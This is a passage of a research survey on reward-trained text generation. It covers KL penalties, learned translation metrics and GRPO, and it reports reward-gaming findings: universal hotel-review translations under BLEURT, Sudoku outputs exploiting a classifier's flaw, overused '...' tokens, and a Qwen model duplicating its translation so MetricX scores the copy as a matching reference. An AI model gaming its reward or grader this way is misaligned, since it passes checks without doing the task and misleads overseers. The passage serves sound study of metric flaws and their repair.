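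The samples for "very positive" differ more than those averages suggest. In 10,000 outputs from the KL-penalised generator, one sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism appeared 4,418 times and another about local news appeared 3,560 times, together making up 80% of the output. A generator trained using REINFORCE with the target's own formula, $p_0(y)\,b(y)$, as the reward produced the first of these sentences all 10,000 times. That reward depends on how probable a text was under GPT-2 but does not reward variety, so its maximum is again a single text.

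The collapse of the penalised generator is harder to explain. With a yes-or-no reward, the optimum multiplies the probability of every positive text by the same factor, so their relative frequencies should stay as they were in GPT-2. As $\beta$ shrinks, this optimum approaches Khalifa and colleagues' target. Unless GPT-2 wrote these two sentences in most of its very positive outputs, which is implausible, the training must have settled far from the optimum. This can happen easily because the divergence that the penalised method minimises rises only slightly when the generator stops producing some texts. A policy gradient also cannot bring back a text that the generator has stopped sampling.

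Korbak and colleagues argue that maximising reward leads to degeneration unless divergence from the starting model is controlled, and that the fixed-target method controls divergence and works well without being reinforcement learning. They draw the stronger conclusion that penalised training succeeds because it matches a distribution, and that it should not be described as maximising reward. The samples support the point about divergence, but they also suggest that the training procedure matters as much as the objective.

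A fixed target can also specify properties of the output as a whole, which a score for each text can't. After GPT-2 was trained on Wikipedia biographies, only 7% of the biographies it generated were about women. Khalifa and colleagues set a target of 50% and reached about 36%.

### What readers notice

In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) had people rate text produced with and without the penalty. A small GPT-2 continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive continuations. They trained the generator with PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change it.

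| Generator | Classifier's sentiment score | Perplexity | Word pairs used only once | Rated sentiment | Rated coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.49 | 32.2 | 47,620 | 3.10 | 3.60 |
| Likelihood training on positive reviews | 0.54 | 35.5 | 51,151 | 3.43 | 3.51 |
| PPO with penalty | 0.60 | 33.8 | 45,158 | 3.58 | 3.46 |
| PPO without penalty | 0.84 | 41.9 | 31,181 | 4.36 | 3.16 |

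Without the penalty, the generator wrote phrases like "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review was about. The number of word pairs that occur only once in all its output fell by a third. Raters found its text much more positive, as the task required, and only somewhat less coherent. They scored samples individually, so the repetition across reviews would hardly have affected their scores. Someone relying on these ratings alone might therefore reasonably choose the generator without the penalty.

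The penalty kept perplexity and variety close to their starting values, but it also limited the generator's gain on the classifier's scale to 0.11, compared with 0.35 without the penalty. For a task that needs only one positive sentence, preserving them may not be worth the smaller gain.

Ramamurthy and colleagues also tested a variant of PPO that lets the generator sample only from its more probable words. This limit didn't replace the penalty, although Guo and colleagues had removed broken caption endings by limiting word choice. Without a penalty, the variant reached a sentiment score of 0.86 and a perplexity of 41.4, about the same as ordinary PPO. Its list of allowed words comes from a recent copy of the generator, so the list changes as the generator does.

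A penalty that keeps the generator close to a bad starting model can do harm. In one task, the generator had to write a sensible sentence containing a few given words. The general-purpose model T5, without training on this task, mostly repeated the words it was given. It still did so after reward training, even with a KL penalty and a further deduction for copying the prompt. Trained on METEOR in this way, it reached a BLEU score of 8.8, against 32.9 for ordinary likelihood training. When reward training started from the likelihood-trained model instead, the same reward raised BLEU to 34.2 and the share of given words used from 94.5% to 97.7%. Likelihood training is therefore still needed to produce a good starting model for the penalty.

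### Whether the penalty itself is needed

These experiments compare penalised training with unpenalised training that runs on unchecked, but not with unpenalised training stopped at the same KL divergence from the starting model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early at a set KL divergence. At equal KL divergence, penalised training scored higher on the reward it was trained on, but no higher on the true reward it stood in for.

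If that result holds for text metrics too, the distance from the starting model matters more than the method of limiting it. An engineer could drop the penalty, monitor the divergence and stop training in time. Knowing when to stop is hard because the reward keeps rising, and without a penalty the outcome depends entirely on that choice. A penalty at least lets training settle at a finite distance from the starting model.

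PPO limits how far each update can move the model, which *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes as another form of KL control. This limit is not enough for long runs, because many small updates can still add up to a large change. Ziegler and colleagues used PPO, and their model still ended up writing "easily easily easily" when trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

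### Learning without sampling

Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, avoided the problem by training the generator only on reference texts, so it was never rewarded for exploiting flaws in a metric. They argued that exploration is of little use in text generation, because no available metric can reliably identify a good text that differs from the reference.

Their method, GOLD, starts from a likelihood-trained model and keeps training on the same references, but weights each token by roughly

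$$p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\times\text{return}_t.$$

In the best version, the return is the sum of the probabilities that the starting model gave to this reference token and the next few. Both factors favour words to which a model gives high probability. Choshen and colleagues had complained that policy gradients hardly teach a generator the words to which it gives low probability. GOLD has the same bias on purpose, on the theory that the reference words hardest to predict are often noise or arbitrary choices that a generator shouldn't imitate. Pang and He set a minimum weight so that such words don't always disappear from training.

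| Training | Questions (BLEU) | News summaries (ROUGE-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 14.23 | 17.10 |
| Likelihood, then policy gradient on the metric | 14.55 | 17.35 |
| GOLD | 16.10 | 17.81 |
| GOLD, then policy gradient on the metric | 16.38 | 18.14 |

GOLD scored higher than the policy gradient on the metrics the policy gradient was trained to raise. Pang and He mixed likelihood updates into the policy-gradient runs to prevent degeneration, which may have limited those runs' gains. With the stronger BART model, people preferred GOLD's output to likelihood training's on questions (38% to 28.5%) and on two sets of news summaries (37.5% to 24.5% and 35% to 21.5%), and rated the rest as ties.

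Part of this could be sharpening. When the program sampled from the 20 most probable words instead of always taking the most probable one, the likelihood-trained model's questions fell from 14.1 BLEU to 10.1, while GOLD's fell only from 16.1 to 15.4. But GOLD was also two points better without sampling. Uniform sharpening doesn't change which word is most probable, so GOLD must have changed which words ranked first.

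Ratings of GOLD's questions also stayed fairly level as the questions got longer, while ratings for the likelihood-trained model dropped on questions of more than 14 words. Pang and He attribute the difference to less exposure bias in GOLD.

Training with GOLD lowers the probability that the model assigns to the references. Perplexity on unseen human questions rose from 29 to 158, because GOLD puts little weight on wordings to which the model assigns low probability. The model's summaries of different inputs contained nearly as many distinct word sequences as before, but a user who asked for several versions of one summary would probably get less variety. Pang and He consider one good output enough for translation, summaries and questions, but not for creative writing. They warn that in open-ended conversation, a model trained with GOLD may keep giving the same common reply.

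## From 2021: learned metrics as rewards

A KL penalty limits how far a generator can exploit a flawed reward, but it does not repair the flaw. By 2020, researchers had neural metrics that agreed with human raters much more closely than BLEU did. Most of these learned metrics are trained on human ratings of texts. As rewards, they should credit accurate paraphrases that BLEU penalises. In some experiments, translations kept their quality even as their BLEU scores fell. In another, a system learned to translate hundreds of different English news sentences as the same German hotel review.

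### How BLEURT, COMET and BARTScore work

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) built BLEURT, a metric based on BERT. It takes an output and its reference together and returns a single score, which they trained it to match to human ratings. Because ratings are expensive, they first trained the network on about 6.5 million artificial sentence pairs. They made these automatically by replacing or dropping words in Wikipedia sentences, or by translating the sentences into another language and back. From these pairs, BLEURT learned to predict BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and several other signals.

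Kendall's $\tau$, a common measure of agreement with raters, is the share of translation pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. On translations into English from a 2017 evaluation, BLEURT reached 0.625 and sentence-level BLEU 0.324. Ignoring ties, this means BLEURT put 81% of pairs in the same order as the raters, and BLEU 66%.

COMET also reads the source sentence. In the main design that Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, describe, a multilingual network turns the source, the output and the reference into vectors $s$, $h$ and $r$. A smaller network then predicts the human rating from

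$$[\,h;\;r;\;h\odot s;\;h\odot r;\;|h-s|;\;|h-r|\,],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. On English–German, $\tau$ was 0.248 for BLEU and between 0.383 and 0.427 for three versions of COMET. Even the best version put more than a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order.

Another version of COMET scores translations without a reference. Such metrics can score a translation of any text, so reward training no longer needs human translations. But there is less to compare the output with, and nothing in the metric's input specifies which language the output should be in. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested both versions on German–English with outputs that should score zero.

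| German–English output | COMET with reference | COMET without reference |
|---|---|---|
| A real system's translations | 0.855 | 0.794 |
| Empty lines | 0.353 | 0.537 |
| Fluent but unrelated sentences | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Unrelated sentences with shuffled words | 0.264 | 0.307 |

When scored without a reference, an empty line scored two thirds as high as a real translation. For 8 of the 550 sentences, the empty line scored higher than the system's translation.

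BARTScore is the log-probability that BART, the pre-trained generator used in some of the style-transfer work, assigns to one text given another. It uses no human ratings. It can measure the probability of the output given the reference, the reference given the output, or the output given the source.

### Why agreement with raters is not enough

*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2022) reports that BLEURT and COMET typically score a second human translation above a machine translation, as professional raters do, while BLEU often scores the machine translation higher. This made it reasonable to train on learned metrics, since a generator that raises such a metric should come closer to human translation. However, SPICE had also ranked human captions above machine ones, and training on it still produced captions that looped.

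A metric's agreement with human raters is an average over outputs from ordinary systems, so the metric can be badly wrong about one output in ten thousand with almost no effect on that average. If it scores such outputs too high, reward training makes them more common. Zouhar and colleagues think COMET gives points to empty lines because its training data probably contained none. Metrics could make the same mistake with anything else that human raters rarely see.

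Using a smaller or faster copy of the metric adds another risk. Such copies are attractive because reward training has to score every sample. Zouhar and colleagues found that running COMET with 16-bit numbers changed almost nothing. With 8-bit numbers on a CPU, the average English–German score rose from 0.822 to 0.852, while $\tau$ fell from 0.274 to 0.109.

### BLEU can fall while the translations hold up

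Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, fine-tuned four systems that translate into English, using either BLEURT or smoothed BLEU as the reward. For each source sentence, beam search supplied ten candidates. The loss compares only the candidate with the highest reward and the one with the lowest:

$$\max\big(0,\;\alpha\,(R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{worst}})-s_{\text{best}}+s_{\text{worst}}\big),$$

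where $R$ is the reward, $s$ the generator's own score for the candidate, and $\alpha$ a constant. Once the better candidate leads by a margin proportional to the difference in reward, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. Plain expected reward has no such stopping point.

| Translation into English from | Likelihood training: BLEU / BLEURT | BLEU reward: BLEU / BLEURT | BLEURT reward: BLEU / BLEURT |
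|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 / 0.167 | 30.98 / 0.164 | 28.94 / 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 / 0.069 | 34.47 / 0.071 | 34.17 / 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 / 0.086 | 35.11 / 0.094 | 33.07 / 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 / 0.154 | 28.92 / 0.174 | 20.75 / 0.202 |

When trained with BLEURT as the reward, the Japanese–English system lost eight BLEU points, more than a quarter of its score. Judged by BLEU alone, the training would have looked like a failure.

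Shu and colleagues then had crowdworkers compare translations of 50 sentences for each of three language pairs, with three workers per comparison. The workers judged meaning, fluency and coverage (whether anything was missing), mostly by reading the reference. The table shows how often the majority preferred the reward-trained system and how often the likelihood-trained one. The rest were ties.

| | BLEURT reward, Japanese–English | BLEURT reward, all three pairs | BLEU reward, all three pairs |
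|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 26% / 29% | 24% / 22% | 26% / 16% |
| Fluency | 24% / 22% | 21% / 21% | 21% / 17% |
| Coverage | 22% / 20% | 23% / 17% | 22% / 16% |

Shu and colleagues' conclusion that training on BLEURT improves meaning and coverage goes further than their results support. A six-point lead measured on about 150 sentences could easily be chance, and training on BLEU produced the same lead on coverage and a larger one on meaning. When workers compared the two reward-trained systems directly, they preferred the BLEURT system's coverage by only 25% to 22%.

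The Japanese–English result is still informative, because the workers saw hardly any difference between two systems eight BLEU points apart. The BLEURT-trained system had changed about 12 words per sentence, in sentences of about 26 words, and a new word adds nothing to the BLEU score if it isn't in the reference. Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while BLEU had fallen, and judged 25 better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse.

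So a fall in BLEU cannot prove degeneration without support from human readers, metrics with different weaknesses, or a count of how often the outputs repeat.

### Six metrics and a hotel review

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, compared six metrics as rewards: BLEU, BERTScore, BARTScore, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, another metric trained on human ratings. They trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions, first by likelihood and then by minimum risk training on each metric. These are the changes on English–German when each reward peaked.

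| Reward | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +1% | +1% | +1% | +5% | +4% |
| COMET | −15% | −3% | +2% | +13% | +11% |
| UniTE | −32% | −12% | 0% | +3% | +19% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15% | −435% | −423% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | −80% | −574% | −397% |

A fall of more than 100% means the score dropped below zero. Training on BLEU changed nothing, probably because the starting model was already the version with the best BLEU score. Training on COMET lowered BLEU but raised the other two metrics trained on human ratings, which fits Shu and colleagues' results. With BLEURT as the reward, BLEU fell to zero and every other metric collapsed.

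This is because the BLEURT-trained system wrote the same German text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. The text says, clumsily, that the hotel's location was excellent and the staff helpful, and it contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit". A version differing by one capital letter appeared another 386 times. Together they made up 36% of the output.

Yan and colleagues call such texts universal translations, because they score well against any reference. BLEURT gave the hotel review 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was an English sentence about sunshine. The system had found the single best-scoring text that the linearity argument predicts, even though that text makes no sense as a translation of almost anything.

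BARTScore failed more widely. Training with it as the reward cut BLEU by at least 98% in five of the six directions, and by 8% in Finnish–English. The German–English system repeated "Mallorca!" over and over, and the two most common versions appeared 141 and 137 times.

BLEURT's failures depended on the direction.

| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET | Steps until BLEURT peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
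| English–German | +15.0% | −100% | −435% | 5,750 |
| English–Chinese | +29.0% | −97% | −349% | 3,500 |
| English–Finnish | +2.2% | −51% | −8% | 1,400 |
| Chinese–English | +1.7% | −7% | +12% | 550 |
| Finnish–English | +0.3% | −4% | +1% | 250 |
| German–English | +0.4% | −1% | +3% | 100 |

None of the runs into English degenerated, which agrees with the results of Shu and colleagues, whose systems all translated into English. They also peaked early. Yan and colleagues kept the version of each system that scored highest on its own reward. This works as early stopping if the score soon levels off. But once a generator starts producing a universal translation, the score keeps rising, and the rule selects one of the most damaged versions.

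### Where universal translations come from

Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the English–German training data, which often repeated sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable". The starting model had therefore learned to write such sentences easily, so reward training could sample and reinforce them.

Common training sentences explain how the system came to produce the hotel review, but not why BLEURT scored it highly. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT's own training data, a mix of similar text and artificial examples, has the same bias. This remains a guess, because they didn't test it by retraining BLEURT on more balanced data.

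Yan and colleagues blame BARTScore's design. A score based on the probability a network assigns to a text favours repetition, as the language-model reward did for Hosking and Riedel's question generator. Yan and colleagues also tried BARTScore in the other direction, using the probability of the reference given the output. The system then learned a fixed ending that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

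### Adding likelihood or a second metric

Yan and colleagues tested two repairs on the English–German system, and both worked. The first was the mixed objective, which raised the metrics trained on human ratings and kept BLEU and BERTScore level when the likelihood loss made up 40% to 60% of the total. The second was to stop the BLEURT-only run before it collapsed, which raised the metrics trained on human ratings more but lowered BLEU and BERTScore.

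The other fix was a metric ensemble, which combines two or more metrics into one reward. Training with BLEURT and BERTScore together no longer collapsed, and COMET and UniTE scores improved significantly. Pairing BLEURT with COMET raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. A hotel review would have to score well on both metrics to earn a high combined reward, and BERTScore compares individual words, so it gives a low score to a text that shares none with the reference.

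To check for repetition, Yan and colleagues measured the entropy of the output sentences.

| Output | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Human references | 11.55 |
| BLEURT reward | 6.58 |
| BLEURT and BERTScore | 11.55 |
| BLEURT and COMET | 11.55 |

Entropy is highest when all 3,003 sentences are different, at $\log_2 3003=11.55$ bits, and both ensembles reached this maximum. The BLEURT-trained system's 6.58 bits correspond to about 96 equally common sentences. But the measure counts two sentences as different even if they differ by only one letter, as the two hotel reviews do, so it confirms a collapse more reliably than it rules one out.

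No human raters scored these translations, so the evidence for both repairs comes from other metrics. Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same pre-trained network tend to rise and fall together. COMET and UniTE have the same one, so the rise in UniTE scores is weak evidence that training on COMET helped. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't detect a flaw that all the metrics share.

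### A reward that is right 99.3% of the time

A translation metric's errors are hard to count because there is no exact standard of correctness. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) therefore ran experiments on Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. They wrote each 9-by-9 grid as a line of 81 digits. The generator receives between 36 and 80 of them and has to fill in the rest so that no row, column or 3-by-3 box repeats a digit.

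The reward was a classifier's estimated probability that the finished grid was valid. Pang and colleagues trained the classifier on a million examples, half of them labelled valid. The examples labelled valid included 500 invalid grids (0.05% of all the data) that they had deliberately mislabelled. These 500 were the only examples that ended in 7.

The classifier was right 99.3% of the time on held-out data, but it accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7 that it was tested on. The accuracy test could not have revealed this because the held-out data came from the same source as the training data. Its few grids ending in 7 had the same wrong label, so the classifier's mistakes on them were counted as correct.

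| | Likelihood training | Reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Valid grids | 74.7% | under 15% |
| Grids ending in 7 | not reported | about 85% |
| Average reward | not reported | above 0.8 |

Only 0.1% of the examples labelled valid ended in 7. A generator that solved every puzzle correctly would have earned about as much reward as one that always ended in 7. But ending in 7 was much easier to learn, because it works for every puzzle, while a valid ending has to fit the particular grid. Captions ending in "with a" had probably spread for a similar reason.

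In a second experiment, all the labels were correct, but 99.9% of the invalid examples had a repeated digit in the last nine digits, which form the bottom row. The classifier could therefore score 99.9% on held-out data by checking little more than that row. The table shows how the classifier rated the generator's samples in the first 1,500 steps of reward training.

| Samples | Number | Average reward |
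|---|---|---|
| Valid grid | 9,638 | 0.999 |
| Invalid, no repeat in the last nine digits | 123,645 | 0.983 |
| Invalid, with such a repeat | 13,053 | 0.670 |

Nearly 93% of the samples without a repeat in the bottom row were invalid, but the invalid ones received only 0.016 less reward than the valid ones. Such a small difference provides almost no training signal for a policy gradient.

Pang and colleagues also trained a classifier only on grids that ended in 1. It wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 in 1,000 that ended in another digit. After reward training, the generator's average reward was above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of its grids were valid. The labels were again all correct, but the generator wrote grids with endings that were missing from the classifier's training data.

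### Three dots and other safe words

The same thing happened with real translations. Pang and colleagues used Chinese–English translations in which experts had marked the errors to train a network to predict whether each word was error-free. They then used the predictions as rewards for a translation system. In principle, scoring each word should solve the old problem of having only one score for a whole sentence.

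However, experts had marked "..." as correct 98.3% of the time, so the network gave it a reward close to 1 wherever it appeared. The total reward was the sum over all words, so each "..." added almost a full point. By the end of training, more than three quarters of the sampled translations contained it. BLEU had been 23.1 after likelihood training and never rose above 21.0 afterwards. The text had also become visibly worse, which is stronger evidence of a decline than the fall in BLEU, which would prove little by itself.

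In other runs the system overused different words. One was "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the words in the expert data and was marked correct about 95% of the time. In one output about the Zika virus, 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". Another run produced "in accordance with" far too often. Banning such words one at a time is unlikely to work, because the system can start overusing another. In a 2023 talk, Pang and colleagues illustrated the problem with a picture of whack-a-mole.

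They also trained a German–English system on a small, fast version of BLEURT. The score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of very long passages became increasingly repetitive. On those passages, outputs in which more than 40% of three-word sequences were repeats averaged a BLEURT score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for outputs with less than 20%. Of the 247,157 rated translations used to build BLEURT, only 58 were as repetitive as the first group. Sellam and colleagues wanted their artificial training pairs to cover errors such as repetition, but none of their three methods for making the pairs deliberately repeats text.

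A summariser was trained for faithfulness, with its reward coming from a classifier that predicted whether the source articles supported the summary. More than 90% of the resulting summaries were at most two tokens long, while the shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens.

### What a larger KL penalty cured

All of these runs already included a KL penalty. On Sudoku, Pang and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and kept the one that gave the highest reward on validation data. They did this deliberately to show how gaming develops, but an engineer might naturally tune a system the same way. Choosing the weight by reward tends to favour one that lets the generator game the reward, for the same reason that choosing the version with the highest BLEURT score favoured the hotel reviews.

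Pang and colleagues expect a larger weight to lower the measured reward and raise the true one. They say this may solve the problem in some experiments, but they don't present a run in which it did. The three dots spread at a weight of 0.1, 100 times the weight used in one well-known chatbot project. For the BLEURT-trained system, repetition remained a problem even at the larger weights.

The penalty is weak against repetition because likelihood-trained generators are already prone to it. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the starting model gives a high probability to the next repeat, so the penalty for that repeat is small. Very short outputs can also be probable under the starting model.

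Pang and colleagues also discuss training a discriminator to reject text that doesn't look human, and retraining the reward on human ratings of the generator's latest outputs. New ratings address the cause directly, as continued classifier training did for style transfer. But expert translation ratings are expensive, and nobody can predict how many rounds of rating and retraining will be needed.

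### Finding a metric's errors by search alone

When a reward-trained generator fails, the metric, the training method or both could be at fault. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, isolated the metric's effect by leaving out reward training. They drew 100 translations of each sentence from a likelihood-trained system. They used COMET to score each translation against all the others, as if those were references, and chose the one with the highest average score.

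Choosing translations with COMET often led to a wrong number or a misspelt name, even when most of the other samples had it right. In one example, the chosen translation gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left a band. Across translations from English to German and German to English, 4.4% of numbers were wrong with BLEU, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, had already found that this kind of search passes on a metric's biases about length and common words.

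Amrhein and Sennrich then altered correct translations and measured how much the average COMET score fell.

| Change to a correct translation | Compared with 100 samples | Compared with human references |
|---|---|---|
| A number | −0.037 | −0.068 |
| A person's name | −0.068 | −0.123 |
| An ordinary noun | −0.232 | −0.360 |

The changes ranged from one digit or letter to a whole number or word. COMET penalised a misspelt noun several times as heavily as a wrong year, although the misspelling is usually harmless and the wrong year is not. The human-reference column, for which the altered texts were the system's own best translations, shows that poor samples were not the only cause. In an earlier test by other researchers, COMET had mostly preferred a correct translation to the same one with a wrong number. It can detect the error, but the penalty is so small that a slightly smoother phrase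 elsewhere in the sentence outweighs it.

To repair the metric, they added about 61,000 examples with damaged numbers and names, and lowered ratings, to COMET's training data. With the strongest correction, a score for how well the numbers matched the source rose from 90.3% to 92.7% on German–English and from 89.1% to 90.2% on English–German. Choosing translations by BLEU still scored higher, at 93.9% and 91.4%. They suspect that COMET's pre-trained network represents different numbers in nearly the same way, and that further training can't easily undo this. On average, the retrained metrics' agreement with human raters differed from the original's by at most 0.006, so this standard test would hardly have distinguished the original metric from the partly repaired ones.

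Search tests a metric less severely than training does. Picking one of 100 samples can make a translation at most 100 times as probable as it was before. That is enough to bring out wrong years, which ordinary samples already contain, but it would almost never bring out a hotel review in response to a news story. Training can raise a text's probability by much larger factors over thousands of steps, so it can reach errors that search does not.

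### Ensembles in front of human raters

Yan and colleagues had no human ratings for their ensembles. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) collected such ratings in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, but for ensembles used in search, not training. They drew 128 translations of each sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and used single metrics or ensembles to choose among them. Raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs.

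Choosing translations by a single learned metric generally gave no improvement over greedy output, and in four cases the translations were significantly worse, even though other learned metrics scored them significantly higher than the greedy ones. As in style transfer, evaluating with a different metric from the one used for choosing was not a reliable safeguard. Earlier studies had found that readers preferred translations chosen by a learned metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mainly from better fluency, which modern generators already have, so the metrics' mistakes about accuracy now matter more.

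The best results came from an ensemble that ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. It combined learned metrics with word-matching ones such as BLEU, and raters found significantly fewer or less serious errors in its choices than in the greedy output. Averaging ranks also avoids the scale problem that had distorted some of the summed rewards in style transfer.

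In one example, an online seller says that an item hasn't shipped yet but can go out in the afternoon. Two learned metrics gave the top score to a fluent translation that says the item is out of stock. Two others scored that translation low, and the ensembles did not select it. Kovacs and colleagues think ensembles work because different metrics make errors on different translations. That protection may be weaker in training, where a generator has thousands of steps to find texts that every metric in the ensemble overrates.

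## From 2024: large language models trained on translation metrics and BLEU

By 2024, researchers who trained translators on metrics were mostly using large language models. These models can write any kind of text and translate only when prompted to, so they can fail in more ways than a purpose-built translator, such as by answering in the wrong language, paraphrasing the source or adding remarks. Some newer metrics also score a translation without comparing it with a human one. Training one model on such a metric raised the share of outputs in the wrong language from 8% to 92%. In 2025, however, a language model trained with plain BLEU as its reward gave answers that readers liked about as much as those from a model trained on predicted human preferences.

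### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Most of these researchers used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training on mathematics problems. For each prompt, the generator writes a group of $G$ outputs, often eight, and the program scores them all. An output with reward $r_i$ then gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards are spread.

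Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Like PPO, GRPO usually limits how much one update can change the generator, and most versions include a KL penalty.

Google had already subtracted the average reward of 15 samples in 2016, so only the division by the spread is new. This division gives each prompt updates of about the same size, whatever the scale of the reward. Four outputs with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do four outputs with rewards of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503. A generator whose outputs have become nearly alike therefore still gets full-sized updates, based on reward differences too small to mean anything. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) saw the reward differences collapse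 late in training and added a small constant to the divisor to limit this effect.

Only differences in reward between outputs for the same prompt affect training, so a constant reward has no effect. If every output for a prompt is in the wrong language and gets the same penalty, all the advantages are zero and the generator learns nothing from the penalty.

### Adding up rewards with different spreads

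*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models to translate English into Japanese or Chinese that is easy to read. The rewards were BLEURT, for accuracy, and a readability score. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards and normalises the sum, so the reward that varies more within the group has more influence. *MO-GRPO* normalises each reward separately before adding them.

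An invented group of four outputs shows the difference.

| Output | Accuracy | Readability | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, each reward normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, difficult words | 0.72 | 0.40 | −1.41 | −0.24 |
| Accurate, easy words | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 | +0.55 |
| Inaccurate, easy words | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.55 |
| Left in English | 0.58 | 0.90 | +1.41 | +0.24 |

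Both scores average 0.65, but the spread is 0.06 for accuracy and 0.18 for readability. Ordinary GRPO therefore pushes hardest towards the untranslated sentence and equally towards the accurate and inaccurate easy versions. When each score is normalised separately, the strongest push is towards the accurate easy version. The untranslated sentence still has a positive advantage, because normalising changes the weight of the readability score but doesn't correct the error in it.

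Ichihara and colleagues show that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's spread divided by the spread of the sum. For two rewards with spreads of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalising each reward separately makes both correlations 0.71.

The untranslated sentence in the table resembles a real output. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, asked in one case to translate a sentence into readable Japanese, wrote in English, "Over the past ten years, our lives have changed a lot because of technology". This scored 0.99 for readability, compared with 0.40 for a Japanese translation. The BLEURT scores differed much less, at 0.57 for the English sentence and 0.69 for the Japanese one, so the sum of the two metrics favoured the English by a wide margin.

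The same model often failed to write Chinese when asked to. In the table, GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with the starting model's.

| English–Chinese, Llama-3.2-3B | Outputs not in Chinese | BLEURT | Judge's win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.7% | 0.69 | – |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 0.62 | 33.2% |
| GRPO without division by the spread | 70.7% | 0.60 | 28.3% |
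| Each reward normalised | 5.6% | 0.71 | 71.7% |
| GRPO with a language penalty | 1.2% | 0.70 | 71.5% |
| Each reward normalised, with a language penalty | 0.6% | 0.71 | 74.0% |

The version of GRPO without division failed just as badly, so the problem comes from adding rewards with different spreads, not from GRPO's final normalisation. A large penalty for text that isn't in Chinese almost completely fixed ordinary GRPO. Normalising each reward before adding them is still useful because, unlike the penalty, it doesn't require anyone to predict how the generator will fail.

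Sampling more outputs per prompt made the imbalance worse. In English–Japanese runs with another model, going from two outputs to six raised readability from 0.77 to 0.87 and lowered BLEURT from 0.67 to 0.64. Normalising each reward separately kept both scores about level. Dividing each reward by a fixed spread, measured beforehand on older data, also prevented the problem. Putting the rewards on comparable scales is therefore the essential step, which Gong and colleagues' weighted sum for style transfer did not achieve.

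Separate normalisation gives every reward equal influence, which is wrong if one matters more or is less reliable than the others. In the English–Japanese run with a Qwen model, normalised training left BLEURT at 0.67 and raised readability only from 0.66 to 0.67, yet the judge preferred the trained model's translations 88.8% of the time. Its preference must have depended on something that neither reward measured, and no human raters checked its choices.

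### Metrics that accept the wrong language

Metrics that work without a reference, which researchers call quality-estimation metrics, make it possible to train on languages for which few human translations exist.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, trained language models on MetricX, a Google metric that runs from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. The paper includes several faulty attempts to translate an English sentence about gymnastics safety into Chinese. MetricX gave near-perfect scores to a Korean version (−2.36), an English paraphrase (−3.08) and a Chinese version with an invented clause at the end (−2.05).

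One small Qwen model exploited a subtler fault in MetricX, which can score a translation with or without a reference. When there is a reference, the input format places it after the translation. The model learned to write its translation, then a heading, then the same translation again in every output, so MetricX treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first. Larger models did not learn to do this.

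*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He and colleagues, 2024) trained translation models on quality estimation. Liu and colleagues say it added hand-written rules to penalise outputs that exploit the metric, and that several of their own failures match earlier reports. Their own remedy adds two checks to the reward.

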